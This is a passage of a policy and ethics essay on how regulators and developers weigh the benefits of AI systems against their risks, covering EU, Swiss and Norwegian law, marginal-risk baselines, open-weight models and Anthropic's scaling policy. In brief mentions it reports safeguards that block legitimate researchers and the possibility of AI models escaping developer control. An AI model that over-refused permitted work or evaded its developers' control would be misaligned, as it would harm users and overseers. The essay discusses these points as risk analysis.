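The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a much stricter list than Article 8. Under Article 5(1)(h), the police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in public places, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database as they walk past. There are exceptions if the use is strictly necessary for one of the following purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
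- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying someone suspected of a serious crime from a separate list, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

This list does not contain the words "in particular", so police cannot use such cameras to catch pickpockets, however many thefts they expect to prevent.

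Even for a listed purpose, Article 5(2) requires the police to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm if they did not use the system and the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned if they did. If a child disappears at a railway station, for instance, scanning faces there for three hours is easier to justify than scanning a whole city for a month. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they must first assess its effects on fundamental rights. They also need permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to allow these uses at all.

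In a 2021 joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban, with no exceptions, on automatically recognising people in public places. They objected that such systems must process the data of a very large number of people to find a few. The rule in Article 5(2) partly addresses this objection because it takes account of everyone whose face the cameras scan. But the rule applies to one operation at a time, and a city keeps its cameras after the operation ends.

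Before a company can market a high-risk AI system, it normally has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a national authority can let a particular system onto the market before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets. Ordinary commercial benefit is not on this list. The permission is temporary, the assessment has to continue, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements.

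The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that it added two prohibitions to Article 5 concerning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment also postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Obligations for stand-alone systems, such as those employers use to select staff, now begin in December 2027, so Article 46 will have little practical use before then.

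### Legitimate interests in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data. One basis is that the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not override. The regulation has no list of permitted interests. AI developers often rely on this basis when they collect training data from the internet, because they could not realistically ask everyone for consent.

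In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained how this test applies to AI models. It has three steps:

1. The developer names an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples include building a conversational assistant and detecting fraud.
2. The processing has to be necessary. If the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that uses no personal data, or with much less data, it fails at this step.
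3. The developer weighs its interest against the effects on the people whose data it uses.

The third step depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted a holiday photograph years ago may not have expected an AI company to train a model on it, even if the photograph was public. The developer can improve its position with additional safeguards, such as leaving out sensitive websites, letting people object before training starts or filtering personal data from the model's answers. Measures the law already requires do not count as additional.

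The Board treats training and deployment separately because they can affect people differently. A company that deploys another developer's model should check whether that developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. The Board did not rule on any particular model. The developer does the weighing first, and a national authority may review it.

This is the weakest version of the test, because the party that would cause the harm also decides, at least at first, whether its own interest is important enough. In Zurich, an independent commission, a licensing office and two levels of appeal had examined the macaque experiments before the case reached the Bundesgericht, and the researchers could not start without a licence. An AI developer can train and release a model before any authority has reviewed its reasoning. If the developer weighed the interests wrongly, the data may already be in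 a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Benefit to society in Norwegian law

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires officials to consider a product's benefits even when it is safe. Under section 10, they may approve the release of a genetically modified organism only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release benefits society and promotes sustainable development. Further regulations suggest questions for this assessment, such as whether the product is needed, whether it helps to solve a social problem and whether it is clearly better than existing products.

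Under the Swiss Act, a large benefit can justify a substantial harm. In Norway, no benefit can make up for a danger to health or the environment. Taken literally, the Norwegian rule would forbid the hypothetical medical system from the previous section because of its small risk of catastrophe, however many lives it saved. Having little or no benefit can also count against a product that seems harmless, and could be enough to stop it.

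There is a good argument for asking about benefits even when a product looks safe. Safety assessments can miss things, so every release carries some unidentified risk, and there is no reason to take that risk if the product brings society nothing. The argument is strong for organisms that can spread and for open-weight models, since nobody can recall either.

If a regulator requires proof of social benefit before release, officials have to predict what will be useful, and they may be bad at it. Many people found uses for personal computers that the makers had not thought of, and a regulator who demanded such proof might have refused to allow the computers. The requirement can also protect established companies, because newcomers have to show that their products are better while existing products stay on the market. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking for evidence of benefit only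 if a release is hard to reverse.

### What a list settles

The rules differ in which purposes they admit and in who does the weighing.

| Rule | Purposes that can count | Who weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Gene Technology Act, Article 8 | Six listed interests and others like them | The authority |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2) | Only the listed police purposes | The police, then a court or independent authority |
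| AI Act, Article 46 | Only the listed exceptional reasons | A national authority |
| GDPR, legitimate interests | Any lawful, specific and real interest | The company, with possible review |
| Norwegian Gene Technology Act, section 10 | Benefit to society and sustainable development | The authority |

A closed list has the clearest effect, because it excludes every unlisted purpose, however large the benefits. A legislature can also list what it forbids. Sprecher notes that Swiss law used to name the permitted purposes of animal experiments, while the revised rules name the forbidden ones. When technology changes quickly, a list of permitted uses may block a good use that nobody foresaw, and a list of forbidden uses may allow a bad one. A list of permitted uses therefore suits dangers that are severe or hard to undo.

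With a list, companies also have to give reasons that others can check. A company has to name an interest and show how its product serves it, rather than simply claim that the product will do more good than harm. The Zurich researchers named stroke rehabilitation, so experts could judge how likely their experiment was to improve it. Checking is harder under the GDPR, because a company has to tell people which interest it relies on but doesn't have to publish its full weighing of that interest against the harm.

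A list of legitimate interests doesn't settle how much each interest weighs. In the case of the 36 macaques, the bodies involved disagreed about what could justify the burden on the animals. Zurich's veterinary office and the health authority above it both put that burden in grade 2, but the office granted the licence, subject to conditions, and the health authority revoked it. The federal veterinary office later supported the researchers, while the commission opposed them.

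Expert commissions can also disagree about the benefit. *Bewertung durch die Kommissionen*, from EKAH, Switzerland's federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, records how two federal commissions assessed depression research on marmosets, which are small South American monkeys. Their members agreed, with one abstention, that the burden on the animals was very high. Most thought the research had a very small chance of producing significant results, but a minority thought the chance was moderate and others felt unable to judge.

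### Whether "substantial economic benefit" admits anything

A critic can say that lists like the Swiss one exclude almost nothing. Nearly every product that people buy brings some economic benefit, and nearly every experiment increases knowledge. If neither fits, an applicant can still propose an interest that is not on the list. AI developers would meet such a test even more easily, since they can plausibly claim that a general-purpose system serves health, the economy and science.

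The wording requires a substantial benefit to society, so a company's profit is not enough. But a large developer could easily argue that its system meets this requirement by making millions of workers more productive.

Accepting an interest as legitimate does not decide the case. Increasing knowledge was a recognised purpose of animal experiments, and the Zurich researchers still lost. EU data protection law applies the same principle on a larger scale. In October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of the Dutch tennis association, which had given sponsors its members' data for payment. The judges accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful. But the association still had to show that the disclosure was strictly necessary, and the judges pointed out that it could have asked its members first.

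This reply depends on someone doing the later steps properly. If a developer weighs its own interests against other people's and nobody checks, a broad item such as economic benefit can be used to justify nearly anything. The Swiss legislature added the closed list in Article 9 for vertebrates, where it expected the most serious harm, rather than rely on weighing alone. A regulator could likewise use a closed list for the most dangerous AI capabilities and keep a broad list for ordinary systems.

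### Weighing without a common scale

Another objection is that harms and interests can't be weighed against each other because they have no common unit. For example, no unit measures both a monkey's distress and the value of a theory of the neocortex. In 1988, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared this kind of task to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. If he is right, a judge who claims to have weighed two interests has only expressed a preference for one of them.

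Alexy answers that judges do not need to measure both interests in the same unit. They can assess how serious the effect on each interest is by that interest's own standards, and then compare a light effect with a serious one. People often do this without a formula. Hardly anyone would let a child go blind to save a museum a few pounds on lighting, even though sight and museum budgets have no common unit.

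The reply works best when the burden and the benefit differ greatly in weight. If both are moderate, those ratings don't show which should prevail. Hehemann accepts that weighing animal experiments is a moral judgement rather than an empirical one, and that it gives authorities wide discretion. Cost-benefit analysis also involves value judgements, but it at least applies the same price in every case, whereas an authority that weighs case by case may treat similar applicants differently without noticing.

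*Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen* (Kley and Sigrist, 2011) describes a more modest purpose for weighing: to stop one value from displacing the others. On this view, the authority first looks for a solution that preserves as much of each value as possible. It might license an experiment with fewer animals, or allow an AI system for hospitals but not for the general public. Such compromises often make the hardest comparisons unnecessary.

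When no such compromise is available, courts and legislatures can still narrow the discretion. The Bundesgericht ranked human health above basic knowledge and held that authorities may depart from the expert commission's advice only for good reasons. Each such ruling makes the next decision easier to predict. AI regulators have few such rulings to follow, so two regulators could apply the same list to the same system and reach opposite results.

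## Which benefits count, and for how much

A regulator that accepts health or economic growth as a legitimate interest still has to decide how much of it a particular AI system will deliver, and to whom. Developers often present very different benefits side by side. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is an assessment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of how well it has served its stated purpose. Examples in the foreword include help with an Ebola outbreak, the discovery of thousands of software flaws and a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. These benefits differ in size, certainty and who receives them.

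### Seven kinds of benefit

Americans hope for better health from AI more than any other benefit. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 of them, 48 per cent ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. Developers and medical researchers also cite this benefit. It goes largely to the public, since a new drug can cure patients who have never used an AI system.

Developers and scientists also cite new knowledge as a benefit. Claude has designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many modern medicines do. According to Anthropic, a specialist usually needs weeks or months for each target. The public benefits if researchers publish such results and others build on them, but most of the gain stays with the company if it keeps them secret.

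A common argument for deploying AI systems that are good at computer security is that they help defend against attacks. Anthropic reports that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing these flaws protects everyone who relies on that software. But if AI systems also make attacks more common, part of this benefit only offsets harm that AI systems caused. A developer should subtract the attacks its models make possible from those they prevent.

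Governments, employers and developers all cite economic output as a benefit of AI. Users and their employers gain first. Other people may gain later through lower prices or higher wages, and some may lose. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents a model of the American economy in 2030. In the model, wages stay flat or rise if growth is moderate, but the fastest growth damages the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers even as it makes society far richer.

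Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gives particular weight to wide access and personal agency (people's power to decide for themselves what to do with AI), which mainly benefit users. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that people should "deeply control the future".

Politicians and companies also appeal to national advantage. President Donald Trump argues that new restrictions would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*. Anthropic supports export controls on AI chips to keep America ahead of authoritarian rivals. One country's lead is partly a loss for others, so much of this benefit disappears in a worldwide total. Who leads may still matter to everyone if the leading country would use AI more responsibly, but that claim needs its own evidence.

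Revenue gives developers a reason to deploy, though they seldom offer it as a reason for the public to accept risk. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Some of this wealth may reach the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a fund for public purposes that will hold 5 per cent of the company's shares if stockholders approve.

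Adding revenue to the other benefits can count the same gain twice. Suppose a customer pays $60 for a service that is worth $100 to her and costs the developer $20 to supply. She gains $40 and the developer gains $40, a total of $80. Adding the $60 of revenue to the $100 of value would give $160, twice the true figure.

| Benefit | Who gains most directly | What would show that it has arrived |
|---|---|---|
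| Health and lives saved | Patients | Fewer deaths, less illness |
| Scientific knowledge | Researchers, later the public | Results that others confirm and use |
| Defence against attacks | Everyone who relies on the protected systems | Repaired flaws, fewer successful attacks |
| Economic output | Users and their employers | More or better products that people use |
| Access and agency | Users | People doing things they could not do before |
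| National advantage | One country | A lasting lead, and some good that depends on it |
| Developer's revenue | The developer and its shareholders | Profit |

### Five tests for a claimed benefit

To justify a risky deployment, a claimed benefit should pass five tests:

1. It is probable. The developer has evidence that the benefit will arrive, and discounts it by the chance that it won't.
2. It depends on this deployment. If patients would get the same cure with existing tools, the deployment adds nothing.
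3. No less risky route yields it. The developer has considered releasing the system to fewer people, with stronger safeguards or in a weaker version.
4. It reaches the people who bear the risk.
5. It is comparable in kind to the harm. Saving lives can justify a risk to life more easily than saving time can.

How much a benefit counts is usually a matter of degree. A benefit that is uncertain, or that people would partly get anyway, still counts, but for less than the developer claims. Looking for a less risky way to get the benefit resembles the necessity step of proportionality. It is stricter in one way, because an alternative that provides slightly less benefit can still be better if it removes most of the risk.

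The fourth test addresses the complaint of the small firm that gained nothing from the flaw-finding system. A strict version would forbid too much. People who live near a vaccine factory bear some risk for the health of strangers, and few would close the factory for that reason. A more reasonable version requires that people who bear a serious risk share in the benefit or receive protection or compensation. Their share of the benefit may also shrink over time. Anthropic's economic researchers warn, according to The Decoder, that the advantages of early adopters could reinforce themselves if people get better at using AI with practice.

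### A medical research tool and a companion chatbot

In a hypothetical case, the developer of a medical research model wants to publish its weights and claims that new drugs will save 500 lives a year. The research has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the expected number is 100. Other tools would save 60 of those people anyway, which leaves 40. Giving access only to vetted laboratories would still save 36 of them. The tests therefore reduce the benefit of publishing the weights to 4 lives a year, less than 1 per cent of the original claim.

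Suppose publication also brings a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of misuse that kills 100,000 people, or 5 expected deaths. With vetted access, the chance is 1 in a million, or 0.1 expected deaths. Publication therefore saves 4 more people than vetted access but causes 4.9 more expected deaths, so the developer can justify deploying the model with vetted access but not publishing it.

The benefit and the harm are the same in kind, since both are measured in lives. The test of who gains is harder to pass, because a pandemic could reach anyone, while the new drugs might be too expensive for most of the world for years.

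Vetting can reduce benefits as well as risks. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviews of biology and security users can take days or weeks, and that its safeguards still block many legitimate researchers. If similar delays cut the number of lives the vetted laboratories save from 36 to 30, publication would save 10 more people than vetting and kill 4.9 more, so it would save more lives on balance.

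A companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or romantic partner, offers a smaller but more probable benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The relief may not last. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) found that people who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

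The case for the chatbot is weaker when we consider whether people could get the same benefit without it. They can already choose among many companion apps, so another one adds little unless it is better or safer. The developer could also reduce the risk by keeping children out, referring users in crisis to a human helpline and no longer rewarding the model for long conversations. Most adults would lose almost nothing from these safeguards, so the comfort users get doesn't justify the extra risk of omitting them.

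Even when users as a group get both the benefit and the risk, the distribution may be unfair, because the users who gain are not always the ones who are harmed. An adult may enjoy a pleasant conversation with a chatbot every evening, while a vulnerable teenager who uses it withdraws from his friends or even harms himself. Relief from severe loneliness may be serious enough to weigh against such harm, but entertainment is not, unless a very large number of small pleasures can make up for a serious harm.

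### Promised and measured benefits

Some of the largest promised benefits are medical. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, allowing doctors to prevent or cure most major diseases. He meant millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and acknowledged that experiments and clinical trials would still take time. If he is right, many people could die because of long delays. But his prediction is about a whole generation of future systems, so a regulator should not count all of that benefit in favor of a single release, for the same reason as in the Swiss macaque case.

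Anthropic's report also gives more specific examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee had Claude turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. Health services can use such findings to save lives, but the figures do not show how many they have saved.

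A count of software flaws has the same limitation, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it. Even a useful discovery can be disruptive. Davis describes how two security firms used AI tools from OpenAI and Google to find a vulnerability in the programming language PHP that affected about 70 per cent of the world's websites. Her magazine's publishing system went offline, though engineers restored it in less than an hour.

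Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts say it has wide leeway in measuring that good. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's report is more credible because it admits that the company blocks legitimate researchers, but it is still the company's own account.

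Independent economists have studied the benefits of AI for programmers in more detail. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who used an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, although the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6 to 46 per cent.

Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily produce more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. The number of code changes rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. Yet MIT Sloan reports that developers started only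 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the study found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. Suppose writing code is 40 per cent of the work on a release. If AI makes writing 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, developers can publish only about 35 per cent more releases.

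AI coding tools may still be beneficial despite these results. App marketplaces exclude the software that companies write for themselves, and an app can improve without attracting more users. Bottlenecks may also ease as companies reorganise their work. But people benefit from software by using it, so a developer that cites the 180 per cent figure as a public benefit is using the wrong measure.

Companies face a similar gap between using AI and gaining from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 per cent of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. The survey received 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The McKinsey report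 adds that companies are still trying to capture more of the benefits that individual workers get from using AI. Higher earnings would be an imperfect measure of benefit, because competing companies may pass their savings on to customers. The number of companies that use agents is an even weaker measure of whether the public has gained.

### Altman's case for accepting some harm

In October 2026, Altman told Politico's newsletter *Decoded* that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency. The Business Times reports that he would not give up either, even for a guarantee against scams, major hacks and other misuse. He said others believe AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory should control it and hand out the benefits, a trade-off he called completely unacceptable. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good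 than bad.

Altman is right that preventing every misuse would require giving up too much. Criminals use email and bank accounts for fraud, but nobody concludes that only a few approved people should have them. A laboratory that controlled the most powerful AI would also have great power over everyone else, which is itself dangerous.

The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he ruled out catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control over AI. In an earlier interview covered by Fortune (2025), he said it was not in society's interest for ChatGPT to help people build bioweapons. His position therefore resembles HSE's, which combines weighing with limits. He did not say how likely a catastrophe would have to be before he refused to deploy a system.

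Developers also have options between control by a single laboratory and open access for everyone. For example, they can offer most abilities widely and restrict a few dangerous ones to vetted users. Altman's argument is a reason not to demand zero misuse, but it does not show that the drawbacks of any particular safeguard outweigh its benefits.

His prediction could also be right about the number of good and bad acts but wrong about their effects. If 1,000 people each save $1,000 with an AI system, they save a total of $1 million. A single attacker could use the same system to cause $5 million of damage, which is more than all of those savings.

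### Small benefits to very many people

Many of the benefits of AI are small, while some of the harms are deaths. Suppose an assistant saves each of 200 million people two minutes a week. If their time is worth $10 an hour, the savings total about $3.5 billion a year. In a cost-benefit analysis that values a statistical life at $13 million, this benefit would outweigh up to 266 deaths a year, although each user saves less than two hours a year.

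The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that they should do it at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything nearly as serious.

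Alastair Norcross defends the opposite view in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Most people agree that one death is less bad than a large number of people suffering something almost as bad as death. That is less bad than a far larger number suffering something slightly milder. After enough steps, the harm is a mild headache. If "less bad than" carries over from each step to the next, one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. Norcross accepts this conclusion and adds that society already behaves as if it were true, since a lower speed limit would save lives but most people prefer to drive faster.

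Driving differs from Scanlon's case because drivers share both the risk and the convenience. If the 266 deaths from the assistant occurred at random among its 200 million users, each user would face an annual risk of about 1 in 750,000 in return for the time saved. Some might reasonably accept that. If the people who died were instead hospital patients who had never used the assistant, those patients would be in the technician's position.

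Alex Voorhoeve proposes a compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. On this view, saving enough people from paralysis could outweigh one death, but no number of saved minutes could. Norcross's argument is also a problem for this view, because wherever Voorhoeve draws the line, two almost equally bad harms will fall on different sides of it.

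Despite that difficulty, the compromise suits decisions about AI better than either extreme. It stops a developer from adding up minor conveniences until they justify deaths, but still lets a regulator count large numbers of people who escape serious illness or poverty. The regulator should not, however, treat a small chance of a large benefit as a small benefit. If a medical system gives each of 200 million people a one in a million chance of a life-saving diagnosis, it will save 200 of them on average.

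### Whether access is itself a benefit

If access to AI is valuable only for what people do with it, a regulator that has already counted the cures, the safer software and the time saved should not count access as a further benefit. Altman mentions people's agency alongside the benefits of the technology, which suggests he values agency separately.

In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person who fasts and a person who has no food may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could choose to eat. If having that choice matters in itself, people can gain from access to an AI system even if they never use it, because they can choose whether to use it.

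In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to value freedom, which is that nobody can predict who will make good use of it. On this view, freedom is largely a means to benefits that nobody can list in advance, which supports the objection to Norway's test of social benefit. But nobody can list all the misuses in advance either, which weakens the argument.

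Agency also matters to the people misuse would harm. A patient whose operation is delayed because attackers have locked the hospital's computers loses control over her life, probably more than a user does when a chatbot refuses a request. How much agency a safeguard takes away depends on what it blocks. An identity check that many people can't pass because they lack the right documents takes away far more than a filter that refuses only help with bioweapons, which leaves almost everyone as free as before.

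## The comparison with what would happen otherwise

A benefit counts for less if people would get it anyway, as when other research tools would have saved the same patients. Developers often reason the same way about risk. If attackers can already do as much damage with other AI systems, deploying one more may add little danger.

Both discounts need a baseline, which is the situation without the deployment. A system's absolute risk is the harm that could come from its use, even if people could have done the same harm with another AI system. Its marginal risk is only what it adds to the risk from other available systems and tools.

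### One system, three baselines

Suppose a developer has built a system that could help attackers black out much of a country, causing $100 billion in losses. Without any AI, the chance of such an attack would be 1 per cent a year. The AI systems already available raise it to 3 per cent, and the models that rivals plan to release in six months will raise it to 3.9 per cent. The new system would bring it to 4 per cent in all three cases, because attackers choose the best tool they can get.

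The system's benefits depend on the baseline too. They are worth $4 billion a year compared with no AI, $800 million compared with today's systems and $150 million compared with the rivals' next models.

| Baseline | Added chance of an attack | Added expected damage | Added benefit | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 percentage points | $3,000 million | $4,000 million | $1,000 million |
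| AI already available | 1 percentage point | $1,000 million | $800 million | −$200 million |
| Rivals' next models | 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | $150 million | $50 million |

The system passes a cost-benefit test if the alternative is no AI, fails if the alternative is today's AI, and passes if the alternative is the rivals' next models. A regulator that barred any release adding more than half a percentage point of risk would approve the system only if the alternative were the rivals' next models.

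No AI is a suitable baseline when a society is deciding whether to allow this kind of technology at all. For a single release, today's systems are usually a better baseline, because people would use them instead. Rivals' future models matter for later years, but in the example they are still six months away. If the developer releases now, society loses $100 million on balance before those models arrive and gains only $25 million in the rest of the year, so the developer should wait.

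Risks and benefits also need the same baseline. A developer could claim a net gain of $3.9 billion by measuring its system's benefits against a world without AI and the risks against rivals' next models. No consistent comparison in the example gives a figure close to that.

### The American debate on open-weight models

The marginal-risk standard became prominent in a dispute over whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to study the question. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), opened a consultation in February 2024 and received more than 300 comments.

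Critics of open models stressed that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Defenders replied that this loss of control does not show how much danger the models add. If a search engine already lets people find instructions for making a poison, a model that repeats them adds little danger.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this reply into a procedure. An analyst identifies a threat, then works out how large the risk is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk open models add, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the uncertain assumptions. For example, an open model can write convincing phishing emails, but a browser that blocks malicious websites works equally well whoever wrote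 the email. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

NTIA took a similar approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It compared open models with closed ones and with other technologies, so that open models would not face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and act if they appeared.

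In practice, this put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted restrictions. A lack of evidence may mean that a model is harmless or that nobody has run the right study. The baseline was also changing. A week before NTIA's report came out, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time, and from then on analysts had to count it among the systems already available.

### "Others will deploy it anyway"

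Developers can also compare their systems with what competitors are about to release. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will deploy similar systems whatever this developer does.
2. Those systems will be at least as dangerous.
3. Holding back would therefore change nothing.
4. Only the difference a developer makes counts for or against its decision.

If all four are true, the danger is no reason for the developer to withhold the system. Withholding it would protect nobody, and users would lose whatever it does better than competing systems.

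The first premise is a forecast, and the developer making it usually wants to release. In the example, a release in six months gains $50 million a year if the rivals' models are out by then and loses $200 million a year if they are not. The developer should commit to that release today only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the rivals will have released their models by then.

Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous systems, and each would hold back if the others did. If each expects the others to release, all three release, and the chance of an attack rises from 3 to 4 per cent. Each can correctly say that the other two would have raised the risk anyway. This argument may excuse each developer individually, but it cannot justify the three releases together, which added an avoidable percentage point of risk.

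Developers need to know a lot about each other to apply the second premise. A rival's model may be just as capable but less dangerous because the rival checks its users' identities or watches for misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, makes some commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether those commitments apply.

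Holding back can make a difference even if rivals release later, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems and may ease the pressure on competitors to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Each release also raises the baseline for the next one. Ten releases that each add 0.4 percentage points add 4 points in total, even though each stays within a half-point limit. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date or capping total risk, as with the risk budgets that Caputo and colleagues discuss.

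The fourth premise is a moral claim. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On that view, the three developers are responsible for the extra percentage point.

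The premise is more plausible if abstaining would make things worse. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous researcher will take the job. Some theories imply that George obviously ought to accept, and Williams objected that they ignore a person's special responsibility for his own actions. Still, few people would condemn George for taking the job to slow the work down.

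### A careful developer at the frontier

Anthropic's case for building dangerous systems resembles the case for George taking the job. The introduction to its policy describes a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

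Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set an absolute standard. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Protection against theft of model weights by very well-resourced attackers, for example, is now on the industry list.

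The older commitment had exceptions, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

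Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests had become ambiguous. It could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so regulation was slow to arrive.
- A single company might find the strongest safeguards impossible. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

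Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also concludes from the ambiguity that most people would think a company was crying wolf if it paused without clear evidence of danger (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He accepts that a pause might one day be the best way to sound the alarm, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

The case for a careful developer is stronger for some risks than for others. Careful training makes a company's own models less likely to escape its control, whatever its rivals do. But attackers can use the least protected system that is good enough, so one company's filters do little to prevent misuse if an equally capable model has none. The filters help most while the careful company's model is the most capable. This gives the company a safety reason to stay ahead, although staying ahead speeds up its rivals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus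 Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that includes the remark "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks that a careful company can influence its rivals even if it isn't leading. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first one.

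If rivals copy Anthropic's safeguards, however, they may also respond to its restraint. It is therefore hard for the company to claim both that its example influences the industry and that a pause would change nothing. It could answer that it can set an example only while it remains among the leaders. That is a reason to avoid a pause of several years, but it barely applies to a delay of a few weeks.

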